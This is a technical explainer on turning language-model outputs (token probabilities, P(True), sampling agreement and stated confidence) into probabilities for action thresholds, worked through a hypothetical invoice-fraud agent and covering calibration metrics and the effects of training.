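# Choosing a confidence signal for AI decision thresholds: token probabilities, repeated samples or stated numbers

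## What an action threshold asks of a probability

A confidence signal is any number that people take from a language model and use as the probability that a claim or an answer is right. It can be the probability the model gives to the word that states its verdict, the probability it gives to "True" when it checks a claim, the share of repeated runs that agree, or a percentage it writes in its reply. Developers use these numbers to decide when a model should answer, when a person should take over, and when an AI agent (a model that works through a task by calling software tools) may take a step that is hard to undo. An action threshold is the probability at or above which a rule permits or requires such a step. The signals often disagree about the same claim, so anyone who writes "at least 95%" into a rule also needs to specify which signal it refers to.

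At a hypothetical company, an AI agent matches supplier invoices against bank payments. It finds payments to a supplier that has no delivery records and shares a bank account with an employee, which looks like fraud. A rule lets the agent report the matter outside the company, for instance to a regulator, only if the probability of fraud is at least 0.95. Whether an agent should ever have this permission is a separate question.

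### The costs behind 0.95

Let B be the good that a true report does, compared with keeping quiet about the same fraud, and let C be the harm that a false report does, compared with keeping quiet about an innocent supplier. If p is the probability of fraud, reporting is worth it when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, that is, when p > C / (B + C).

The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the harm a false report does to the good a true one does. If the harm is 19 times the good, the cutoff is 19/20, or 0.95. A ratio of 4 gives 0.8, the worked example in the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), and a ratio of 99 gives 0.99.

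Doctors have had this formula for about fifty years. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, trace it to Pauker and Kassirer, who compared the expected harm of treating a patient with that of not treating. They set the cutoff at 1/(r + 1), where r is the harm of wrongly holding back divided by the harm of wrongly acting. With r at 1/19, the cutoff is again 0.95. Because harms are often harder to quantify than probabilities, Nixon and colleagues also start from a probability and work out the ratio that would justify acting. A patient with a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection needs antibiotics now only if under-treating is at least about 16 times as bad as over-treating. Similarly, a fraud probability of 0.70 justifies a report only if a false report does less than 2.3 times as much harm as a true one does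 good. Whoever sets the agent's threshold at 0.95 is assuming, knowingly or not, that this ratio is 19.

B and C must both be measured from the same baseline, which is easy to get wrong. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) found this mistake in a widely used set of loan data. The cost table assigned a cost to refusing a good customer but none to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same after either refusal. In the fraud case, the likely mistake is to count the stolen money twice, as a cost of not reporting and as a benefit of reporting, which doubles B and lowers the cutoff from 0.95 to 0.905.

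The derivation also assumes that the agent can only report or do nothing. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) similarly criticizes traditional cost-based classifiers for forcing a verdict on every case, with no option to abstain. The invoice agent could pull more records or tell the company's audit committee. If telling the committee secured half the benefit of an outside report and did no harm when the supplier was innocent, the outside report would add only B/2, and its cutoff would rise to 0.974.

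*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to testing language models. It proposes that models be told in the test instructions to answer only if they are more than t confident, with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. The penalty is 9 points when t is 0.9 and 19 when t is 0.95. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained models on rewards of this kind. They also prove that accuracy on the answered questions will be at least t if the model answers exactly when its probability of being right exceeds t and that probability is the true one. They state that this is an ideal case. With t at 0.9, the highest target they tested, their four-billion-parameter model declined about 49% of questions across eight benchmarks and got about 81% of the rest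 right.

### Probability of what?

The p in the formula is the probability that a claim about the world is true, in this case that these payments are fraudulent. It is easy to confuse this with the probability that the model's answer is correct or that the agent's task succeeded.

When a model answers "no" to a yes/no claim, the probability that the claim is true is 1 minus the model's confidence in that answer. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) writes p for the probability that the claim holds and defines the confidence of the verdict as the larger of p and 1 − p, so confidence never falls below 0.5. A model that answers "no fraud" with 90% confidence therefore gives fraud a probability of 10%. Software that skips the subtraction can report a supplier for fraud when the model's output points to innocence. This happens if the model answers "no fraud" with 97%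 confidence and the program compares 0.97, rather than 0.03, with a reporting threshold of 0.95.

If "insufficient evidence" is a third permitted answer, the answer probabilities no longer give the probability of fraud. Suppose the model puts 0.90 on "insufficient evidence", 0.08 on "fraud" and 0.02 on "no fraud". The first answer describes the file, not whether the supplier committed fraud, so the probability of fraud could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.98, depending on how often thin files conceal fraud. Dropping that answer and rescaling the other two gives 0.80, which ignores nine tenths of the probability the model assigned. A developer who wants p has to ask a question whose only answers are "fraud" and "no fraud", and handle thin evidence separately in the rule.

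Task success is even less closely related to p. The invoice agent's task is to reconcile the accounts, and it could do that correctly but misjudge the supplier, or get a currency conversion wrong but be right about the fraud. One run also contains many claims. If an agent makes twenty independent judgements, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is only about 36%. So even a good estimate of whether a run will succeed can't replace the probability that any single claim in it is right.

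### What a language model computes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of the name "DEEPSEEK", which the model receives as D, EEP, SEE and K. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to one and form the next-token distribution. To produce text, the software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again.

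The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Three tokens at 0.9 each give a probability of about 0.73. Long answers therefore look less probable than short ones, even when they are no less true. Software usually stores the logarithm of each probability, called the logprob, so that it can add logprobs instead of multiplying probabilities. A probability of 0.95 has a logprob of about −0.05, and one of 0.5 has a logprob of about −0.69.

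Temperature (T) is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the software draws a token. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If the model gives "fraud" 0.8 and "no fraud" 0.2 at T = 1, the software draws "fraud" 94% of the time at T = 0.5 and 67% of the time at T = 2, even though the evidence about the supplier is the same. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) argues that the spread of sampled answers comes from random drawing, and that reading it as uncertainty about the world requires an extra assumption, which most work on sampling leaves unstated.

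Chain of thought is reasoning text that developers prompt or train a model to write before its answer. The answer's token probabilities then depend on the reasoning as well as the question. If the invoice agent writes three paragraphs arguing for fraud before it answers "fraud", the probability of that word is conditional on those paragraphs.

### Calibration, discrimination and resolution

A signal is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the claims it scores at 0.8 are true. It discriminates if it ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever scale it uses. Its resolution is the number of distinct values it takes in practice, which determines how finely users can set a threshold.

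Ten verdicts are enough to illustrate the usual measures. The model gives five of them a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6, and two of those are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of all verdicts. Here, half the verdicts have a gap of 0.1 and half a gap of 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that ECE depends on the number of bins, and that a model with high accuracy can score deceptively well by reporting high confidence on every verdict. Matta and colleagues give the extreme case of a signal that always reports the model's overall accuracy, here 0.6. Its ECE is exactly zero, but it is useless for telling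 one verdict from another.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, detects that failure. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong verdicts make 24 pairs. The right verdict has higher confidence in 12, the two tie in 10 and the wrong verdict has higher confidence in 2, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. A constant signal gets 0.5. The AUROC depends on which groups a paper compares. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* computes one AUROC for p, comparing claims that hold with claims that do not, and another for confidence, comparing correct with incorrect verdicts. The fraud rule depends on the ranking of claims, which the first AUROC measures.

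An accuracy-rejection curve shows how accuracy changes as a user discards the least confident verdicts. In the example, accuracy is 60% with none discarded and 80% without the five at 0.6. No threshold gives anything in between, because the signal has only two values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, therefore argue that the curve must be drawn in steps, because a sloping line would imply cutoffs that don't exist. When Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, stated its confidence on a set of film-review sentences, it used only eight values. More than half of its answers got exactly 95%, so changing the threshold from "at least 0.95" to "more than 0.95" would reject all of those answers. A user could reach 97.9% accuracy by rejecting 23.6% of the answers, but the next available step,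 to 98.7%, required rejecting 39.7%.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) summarises a rejection curve in one number. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) defines the curve as the error rate as an oracle replaces answers with correct ones, starting with the most uncertain. The PRR is the area by which the signal beats random rejection, divided by the area by which a perfect ranking would beat it. One is optimal, zero is no better than chance, and a negative value means that the signal tends to rank wrong answers as more certain than correct ones. The ten verdicts have a PRR of 0.42 if ties are split at random. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, prefer the PRR to ECE for judging when a model should abstain, because it isolates the ranking and depends little on the model's accuracy. This makes the PRR suitable for comparing rankings,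 but it isn't enough for applying the threshold C/(B + C), which is a probability, because a signal can rank answers well on any scale.

### Only the top of the scale counts

The fraud rule uses only the part of the signal at or above 0.95. Summary measures can look good even when that part is badly wrong. Suppose the agent scores 1,000 suspicious payments over a year, and investigators later determine whether each was fraudulent.

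| Probability of fraud given by the signal | Payments | Fraudulent | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 30 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 200 | 60 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 150 | 105 | 0.70 |
| 0.97 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |

The ECE is 0.0085, less than one percentage point, and the AUROC for telling fraud from innocence is 0.86. Either would be a good result in most papers. But the agent files reports only for cases in the bottom row, and ten of its fifty reports accuse innocent people. With B = 1 and C = 19, the true reports add 40 and the false ones subtract 190, for a net loss of 150, so the agent would have done better by never reporting. If the probability of 0.97 had been accurate for these cases, the expected gain from the fifty reports would have been 20.

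The average hides the error in the bottom row, which has the highest scores, because that row holds only a twentieth of the payments. *Beyond ECE* (2026) argues that the measure is generally dominated by low-confidence predictions, where errors do least harm, and misses errors in high-confidence ones. Maximum calibration error, which takes the worst bin instead of the average, would show the gap of 0.17. *Socrates Loss* (2026) acknowledges that the worst case often matters more in high-stakes use, but does not report maximum calibration error because a bin with few cases can vary widely. That concern is fair, and it applies most to the bin the fraud rule needs. Ranking measures can also miss this region. *ReDAct* (2026), a study of when an agent should hand over to a larger model, computes its PRR only up to 50% rejection, while a rule that acts on the top twentieth of fraud scores operates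 at 95%.

Language models' confidence has also proved unreliable in the tail. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, compared models' self-reported confidence with their success at filling gaps in equational proofs. They found that many of the models were miscalibrated, chiefly through overconfidence, and concluded that simply thresholding the reported number is unreliable.

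Checking the top bin separately helps, but errors can cancel out within it. Suppose 100 payments are scored at 0.95 and 95 prove fraudulent, so the bin looks perfectly calibrated. Eighty are duplicate invoices, of which 79 are fraudulent. The other 20 are payments to firms connected with an employee, as in the running case, and only 16 of those are fraudulent. For that kind of payment, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a fraud rate of 0.80. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) shows how overconfidence in one region and underconfidence in another can produce a calibration plot that looks fine.

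Calibration can also fail when the signal is used at a new company with a different base rate of fraud. If a score of 0.95 was correct among payments of which half were fraudulent, the evidence moved the odds of fraud from even to 19 to 1. At a company where one suspicious payment in twenty is fraudulent, the odds start at 1 to 19, so the same evidence only brings them to even, a probability of 0.50. This follows from Elkan's proof of how a probability should change when only the base rate does.

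## How the four signals are computed and what each one measures

Suppose the invoice agent's prompt contains the whole file on the suspicious supplier: the payments, the missing delivery records and the bank account the supplier shares with an employee. The developer needs a probability of fraud to compare with the threshold of 0.95. She can get one from the same model and file in four ways, and in each, small choices can move the number across the threshold.

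### Label probability

The developer ends the prompt with "Are these payments fraudulent? Answer yes or no" and reads the probability of the next token. The model first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where sᵢ is the score of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores. If "yes" and "no" were the only tokens, a threshold of 0.95 would require the score of "yes" to lead by ln 19, or about 2.94.

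Other tokens always receive some probability. Suppose the model gives 0.60 to "Yes", 0.12 to "yes", 0.06 to "No" and 0.02 to "no", and the remaining 0.20 goes to openings such as "The" or "Based". The label probability is 0.60 if the software reads only the "Yes" token, 0.72 if it adds the probabilities of "Yes" and "yes", and 0.90 if it then divides that sum by the total for both verdicts, 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08). The last figure suits the fraud rule best because the remaining 0.20 mostly reflects how the reply might begin. But the result could still be 0.90 if the two verdicts had a combined probability of only 0.01, so the software should also check that total.

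This problem is worse with chat models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that they usually open with a word like "Certainly" or "Sure", and that their first-token probabilities match their accuracy poorly. The developer has to read the probability where the verdict appears, or force the model to give its verdict first.

Verdicts with different numbers of tokens are also harder to compare. Suppose the permitted answers are "fraud", one token at 0.70, and "no fraud", two tokens at 0.25 and 0.96, whose product is 0.24. Dividing by the total gives "fraud" a probability of 0.70/0.94, or 0.74. Some developers instead average the logprob per token, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that an answer doesn't score lower just because it is longer. "No fraud" then counts as √0.24, or 0.49, and "fraud" drops to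 0.59. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) remark in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this length normalization works in practice but has little theoretical justification, since it assumes that uncertainty is unrelated to length.

For a yes/no question, it is easier to make every verdict a single token. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this with lettered options and found that their largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The model has to see the options first, because otherwise its probability is split between paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, because even the largest model chose it too rarely. Adding "insufficient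 evidence" to the invoice agent's options would probably have a similar effect.

### P(True)

For P(True), the developer shows the model a finished claim and has the model judge it. In the prompt that Kadavath and colleagues used, the question comes first, then a proposed answer, then two options, (A) True and (B) False. The software reads the probabilities of the two options and divides:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False")).

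If the model gives 0.66 to "True" and 0.22 to "False" for the claim "The payments to this supplier are fraudulent", P(True) is 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.22) = 0.75. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) uses the probabilities of the words themselves instead of the option letters, and first adds up the probabilities of variants such as "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a leading space.

For a plain yes/no claim, P(True) is nearly the same as the label probability. They differ when there are several rival answers, because label probabilities must add up to 1, while P(True) is computed for each answer separately and its values can add up to anything. The model could give 0.75 to "The payments are fraudulent" and 0.45 to "The payments are legitimate". Matta and colleagues tested this on factual questions with an open reasoning model from Alibaba. For each question, they added up the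 P(True) values of the model's different answers. The totals should have been 1 but were off by 4.1 on average. Testing the opposite claim on the invoice agent's model is an easy way to catch the same fault.

Kadavath and colleagues first tried P(True) on answers written by people, pairing the correct option of a multiple-choice question with a randomly chosen wrong one. Their 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated over most of the scale but overconfident near the ends, including the end that the fraud rule uses. They then had the models judge their own sampled answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. The researchers suggest that a model's own answers are hard to sort because they lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at sorting the answers of smaller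 models.

More worked examples mainly improved calibration and did less to help rank right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as code. Almost all of these results come from models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so they are weak evidence of the absolute numbers a current chat model would give.

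The wording of the verification prompt also matters. Phalod tested a small Qwen model on questions built around popular misconceptions and changed only this prompt, rewording it as an audit of the answer. AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.620.

### Sampling agreement

To measure agreement, the developer runs the same prompt several times with random sampling, extracts the verdict from each reply and counts how often each verdict appears. If 8 of 10 runs end in "fraud", the sampling agreement on fraud is 0.80.

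Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the procedure as a way to get better answers. They sampled 40 chains of thought per question and kept the most common answer, which raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They reasoned that sound chains tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers because there are many ways to go wrong. Using the vote share as a confidence signal relies on the same hypothesis.

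They also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the whole text behind it, normalized for length. This gave 74.1%, slightly below the plain vote, because the model gave nearly the same probability per token to every chain. They concluded that these probabilities did not separate correct from incorrect solutions well. Multiplying or averaging the token probabilities of an entire chain of thought therefore mostly measures how fluent the text is.

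Agreement depends on whether failed runs are counted. If six runs end in "fraud", one ends in "no fraud" and three run out of tokens, agreement is 0.60 across all runs or 0.86 across those that finished. Matta and colleagues exclude refusals and unfinished runs. That seems risky for the fraud rule, because the runs that fail may be those where the evidence was hardest to reconcile.

Free-text answers need an extra step, since two runs can give the same explanation in different words. Kuhn and colleagues have a smaller model check whether each of two answers, read together with the question, implies the other. If both implications hold, the answers go into one cluster, and the cluster's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its members. They then compute the entropy over the clusters, which they call semantic entropy:

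SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

where x is the prompt and the sum runs over the clusters c. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one meaning and grows as it spreads. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". Treated as three answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Once the first two are merged, the entropy is 0.33. The implication check is itself fallible: it agreed with human labels on 92.7% of 300 hand-checked cases from one question set and 95.5% from another.

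Semantic entropy ranks questions by how much the model's answers vary, but it isn't a probability, so the fraud rule can't use it directly. The entropy is 0.20 whether fraud or innocence has a 95% share of the answers, so the developer needs the probability of the "fraud" cluster.

### Stated confidence

A stated number is a probability that the model writes in its reply. The developer adds an instruction such as "Give the probability, from 0 to 1, that the payments are fraudulent", and the software extracts the number, such as "0.95", from the reply. This works even when the model's provider does not reveal token probabilities.

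The idea became established with *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), which trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. The researchers chose arithmetic because GPT-3's strengths there differ greatly from people's, so the model could not succeed by copying how people express doubt. Its stated numbers were reasonably well calibrated, even on types of question it had not trained on, and they were not just its token probabilities written out. A stated number can therefore contain information that the label probability lacks, and presumably vice versa.

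Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, dropped the training and prompted chat models for their confidence. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, describe the two main prompts. With one, the model gives an answer and its confidence. With the other, it gives several guesses and a probability for each, and the software keeps the guess with the highest probability. Giving several guesses forces the model to consider alternatives, but the probabilities may be inconsistent, as in one illustration where two rival answers get 110% between them. Wang, Ma and Liu instead instruct the model to list all possible answers, plus "None of the above" for open questions, and to make the probabilities add up to 1. On open-ended questions, the expected calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was 0.277 with a single number, 0.186 with two guesses and 0.100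 with a full distribution.

The model and the questions were the same in all three cases, so a stated number is partly a product of the instruction that elicited it. It is also a random draw. If the model puts 0.6 on writing "95" and 0.3 on writing "80", a second run may well fall below the threshold that the first one passed. (Some researchers average over the possible digits, weighting each number by its token probability.)

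### One chain of reasoning or many

When a model answers without reasoning first, sampling agreement at temperature 1 measures the same quantity as label probability. Every run draws its verdict from the same distribution, so the share of runs that answer "fraud" converges on the label probability as the number of runs grows. A developer who can read a label probability of 0.80 learns nothing more from a thousand samples. At other temperatures, agreement and label probability differ. With only two verdicts, a label probability of 0.80 gives an agreement of 0.88 at temperature 0.7, the setting Wang, Wei and colleagues used for PaLM, and nearly 1 as the temperature approaches zero. Agreement figures from papers that used different temperatures therefore can't be compared directly.

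With a chain of thought, the label probability depends on what the model happened to write first. Let x be the prompt, r a chain of thought and v the verdict. Then

P(v | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(v | x, r).

The left side is the probability of the verdict before the model writes any reasoning. The right side is the average label probability at the end of every possible chain, weighted by how likely the model is to write that chain. There are too many chains to add up, but sampling at temperature 1 gives an estimate. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) explains in these terms why majority voting works, since the vote estimates which answers many plausible chains support.

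Suppose the invoice agent's model writes ten chains about the supplier. Eight end in "fraud", with a label probability for fraud of 0.99, and two end in "no fraud", with a label probability for fraud of 0.01. A developer who runs only one chain gets either 0.99 or 0.01. Over all ten chains, agreement is 0.80 and the average label probability is 0.794. The rule at 0.95 would therefore fire on eight of the ten chains if each were run alone, but not on the average.

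Which number is closer to the truth depends on why the chains differ. Suppose they differ by chance alone: 80 of 100 suppliers are fraudulent, and for every supplier, guilty or innocent, 80% of chains end in "fraud". Running one chain per supplier gives about 80 readings of 0.99. Only 64 of those suppliers are fraudulent, so the agent files 16 false reports, and a supplier with a reading of 0.99 has an 80% chance of being fraudulent.

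Now suppose chains end in "fraud" 99% of the time for the fraudulent suppliers and 4% of the time for the innocent ones. One chain per supplier again gives about 80 high readings and 20 low ones, but 99% of the high readings now belong to fraudulent suppliers, so the reading of 0.99 is exactly right. With only one chain per supplier, the developer could not tell the two companies apart without learning which suppliers were fraudulent.

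Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that confidence before reasoning and confidence after it are different quantities, so they should not be expected to agree. The first is the chance that the model will get the question right, averaged over all the reasoning chains it might write. The second is the chance that a particular answer is right, given the chain that led to it. If the model adds up the invoices in its chain and finds that each is just below the limit for a manager's approval, the probability of fraud should rise. If it only restates its suspicion more forcefully, the probability should not change. The label probability can jump to 0.99 in both cases, and measuring how often the jump is justified requires cases with known outcomes.

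### How many samples 0.95 takes

With ten samples, the agreement rate can take only eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.95 requires all ten to agree. Even if the model answers "fraud" only 80% of the time in the long run, all ten samples will be "fraud" by chance with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

If all n samples return "fraud", the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on long-run agreement is the value p at which this result has a 5% chance, so pⁿ = 0.05. This is the unanimous case of the exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

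| Samples ending in "fraud" | 95% lower bound on long-run agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.49 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.74 |
| 40 of 40 | 0.93 |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |
| 92 of 93 | 0.95 |
| 299 of 299 | 0.99 |

Even the 40 samples that Wang, Wei and colleagues used are too few to establish an agreement of 0.95. That takes 59 samples if every run gives the same answer, and 93 if one differs. This is a lot of computing for one supplier when each run is a long investigation of a company's accounts. Averaging the label probabilities at the ends of the chains removes the noise from sampling the last token, but it doesn't remove the variation between chains, which made up nearly all the variation in the example above.

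The bound also holds only for one wording of the prompt. When Matta and colleagues asked for the same fact in two phrasings, agreement shifted by 0.16 on average. Some of that shift was sampling noise, since they drew only 16 runs per phrasing, but the result suggests that trying a second phrasing may be more informative than drawing a fifty-ninth sample.

### Why a shared mistake looks certain

A lower bound of 0.95 on agreement measures how consistently the model reaches the same answer, not whether the supplier committed fraud. Suppose the supplier sells software licences, which never produce delivery records, and the shared bank account is a data-entry error. A model that treats missing delivery records as a sign of fraud will make the same inference in every run, so all 59 runs end in "fraud" and the bound is 0.95 even though the supplier is innocent. More samples would make the estimate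 of agreement more precise but would not correct the mistake.

Matta and colleagues use the term sampling faithfulness for the assumption that the spread of sampled answers reflects what the model believes. Even if that assumption holds, the model's beliefs can be wrong, so the fraud rule also needs the assumption that they match the facts. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) say that semantic entropy detects only confabulations, which are wrong answers that are arbitrary and so vary from one run to the next. It does not detect errors that a model repeats consistently.

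The other signals share this weakness. The label probability, P(True) and the stated number all come from the same model reading the same file, so the same habit of inference would raise all three. Agreement among the signals is therefore weak extra evidence. The share of a model's errors that are repeated has to be measured, and it probably varies by subject. Repeated errors seem likely where a model has misunderstood an accounting convention.

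### Why pretraining favours calibration

The formulas say how to obtain a number. Whether 0.95 then means anything like 95% depends on how the model learned to produce it.

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose that, in contexts the model cannot tell apart, "yes" follows 80% of the time and "no" the other 20%. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average loss is

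−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q).

The average loss is 0.50 at q = 0.80, 0.64 at q = 0.95 and 0.93 at q = 0.99. Its derivative is zero only when q equals the true frequency, which is 0.80 here, and this holds for any true frequency. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. Exaggerated confidence raises the average loss, so pretraining pushes token probabilities towards frequencies.

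However, these frequencies come from text. If people who write about suppliers without delivery records allege fraud more often than it occurs, the model lowers its loss by predicting fraud at that higher rate.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of why ordinary pretraining on tokens should also produce calibration over the meanings of whole answers, however they are phrased. It finds this calibration even in models with under a billion parameters. On this theory, the model must encode how its probability is spread over the possible answers before it starts to write. This condition plausibly fails when the answer depends on a long chain of thought, and the theory predicts that such reasoning can break calibration.

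### What later training changes

After pretraining, developers train a model to be a useful assistant, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the replies that people prefer. Most rewards used in this training are not proper scoring rules. The simplest gives one point for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one. If fraud is the right verdict 80% of the time and the model answers "fraud" with probability q, its expected reward is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.6q. This is highest at q = 1, so training pushes the model's probability of answering "fraud" from 80% toward 100%.

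OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 made the effect widely known. As Matta and colleagues recount, it found that calibration was worse after RLHF than in the pretrained model. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the pattern has appeared elsewhere. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three versions of the open model Mistral 7B: the pretrained version, a version that was also trained to imitate example replies, and a version that was then trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The third was significantly miscalibrated, while the first two, whose training losses are proper scoring rules, were better calibrated.

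Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF model looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two possible verdicts, that adjustment lowers a label probability of 0.99 to 0.86, and the raw probability has to reach 0.9994 before the adjusted one reaches 0.95. A developer who compares the raw probability with the 0.95 threshold would report suppliers whose adjusted probability is as low as 0.76. Kadavath and colleagues warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct, and nothing in the theory rules this out.

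Training may not be the only cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* notes that earlier studies tested assistant models only in the chat format, so they could not separate the effect of training from the effect of the format.

The same probability can correspond to very different accuracy in different models, so changing the model while keeping the threshold can change how often the answers that pass it are right. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on questions from the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time. Answers with a similar probability from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, were right 55% of the time.

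Stated numbers might be the better choice if later training damages token probabilities. Tian and colleagues tested the 2023 versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on three sets of questions and found that stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the model's token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error.

### Rewarding honest numbers

Developers can also train the stated number directly. A widely used reward, known as RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), is

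R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer at 0.95 earns 0.9975, a wrong one at 0.95 earns −0.9025, and a wrong one at 0.20 loses only 0.04. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when c equals p. The squared error, also called the Brier score when averaged over many answers, is thus another proper scoring rule.

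The penalty is small where the fraud rule is most sensitive to errors. In the earlier table of 1,000 payments, the signal gave 0.97 where the true share of fraud was 0.80. During training, that error would reduce the model's reward by (0.17)², or about 0.03 per case, compared with a full point for a right answer. With the harms and benefits used to set the 0.95 threshold, each report filed on such a number does, on average, net harm equal to three times the benefit of a correct report. A developer who cares about one threshold could weight errors near it more heavily, but the standard reward doesn't.

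The method works on the problems used in training. Finlay and colleagues trained models to state one number before reasoning and one after. The target for the first is the share of sampled attempts that succeed, and for the second it is whether the model's answer after reasoning was right. The table gives the calibration error of the second number for their seven-billion-parameter model, which was trained only on maths problems.

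| Test questions | Before this training | Reward for correctness only | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, as in training | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.028 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.082 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.093 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.296 |

The maths figure looks somewhat better than it should, because they picked the best training checkpoint on the same questions. The other rows don't have this problem, and their errors are larger. On SimpleQA, where the model got only about 5% of answers right, its stated confidence was still off by 30 percentage points. Kadavath and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in 2022, when they trained a model to predict whether it would know the answer to a question. Its predictions were well calibrated on the trivia it trained on but often poor on other tasks.

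One rival method that Finlay and colleagues tested on a larger model behaved much like the constant signal described earlier, with a low calibration error (0.023) but an AUROC of only 0.508.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, explain part of this. Before any calibration training, the three open models they tested stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of replies, whether or not the answers were right. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes, and the paper proves that the push towards or away from a given number is proportional to how often the model already writes it. A model that almost never writes "0.30" therefore barely learns when it should. In their test with RLCR, accuracy fell by 39.1% from an easier set of maths problems to a harder one, while mean confidence fell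 by only 9.7%.

Their solution is to add a round of imitation training before RLCR. They sample 50 answers per question and give each a target halfway between the question's success rate and the correctness of that answer. If 40 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.90 and the wrong ones 0.40, so the average target is still 0.80. They then show the model equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that it learns to write low numbers as well as high ones. On eight maths benchmarks, the calibration error of an eight-billion-parameter model was 34.4 percentage points at the start, 14.5 after RLCR alone and 8.6 after imitation training followed by RLCR. On eight benchmarks outside maths, the errors were 46.9, 31.2 and 18.2.

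The proofs show that a model earns the highest expected reward on the training questions by stating its confidence honestly. They do not establish that the model will learn to do this in training, or that a model which learns it on maths problems with checkable answers will also do it when assessing a supplier's bank records.

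## Head-to-head comparisons on single questions

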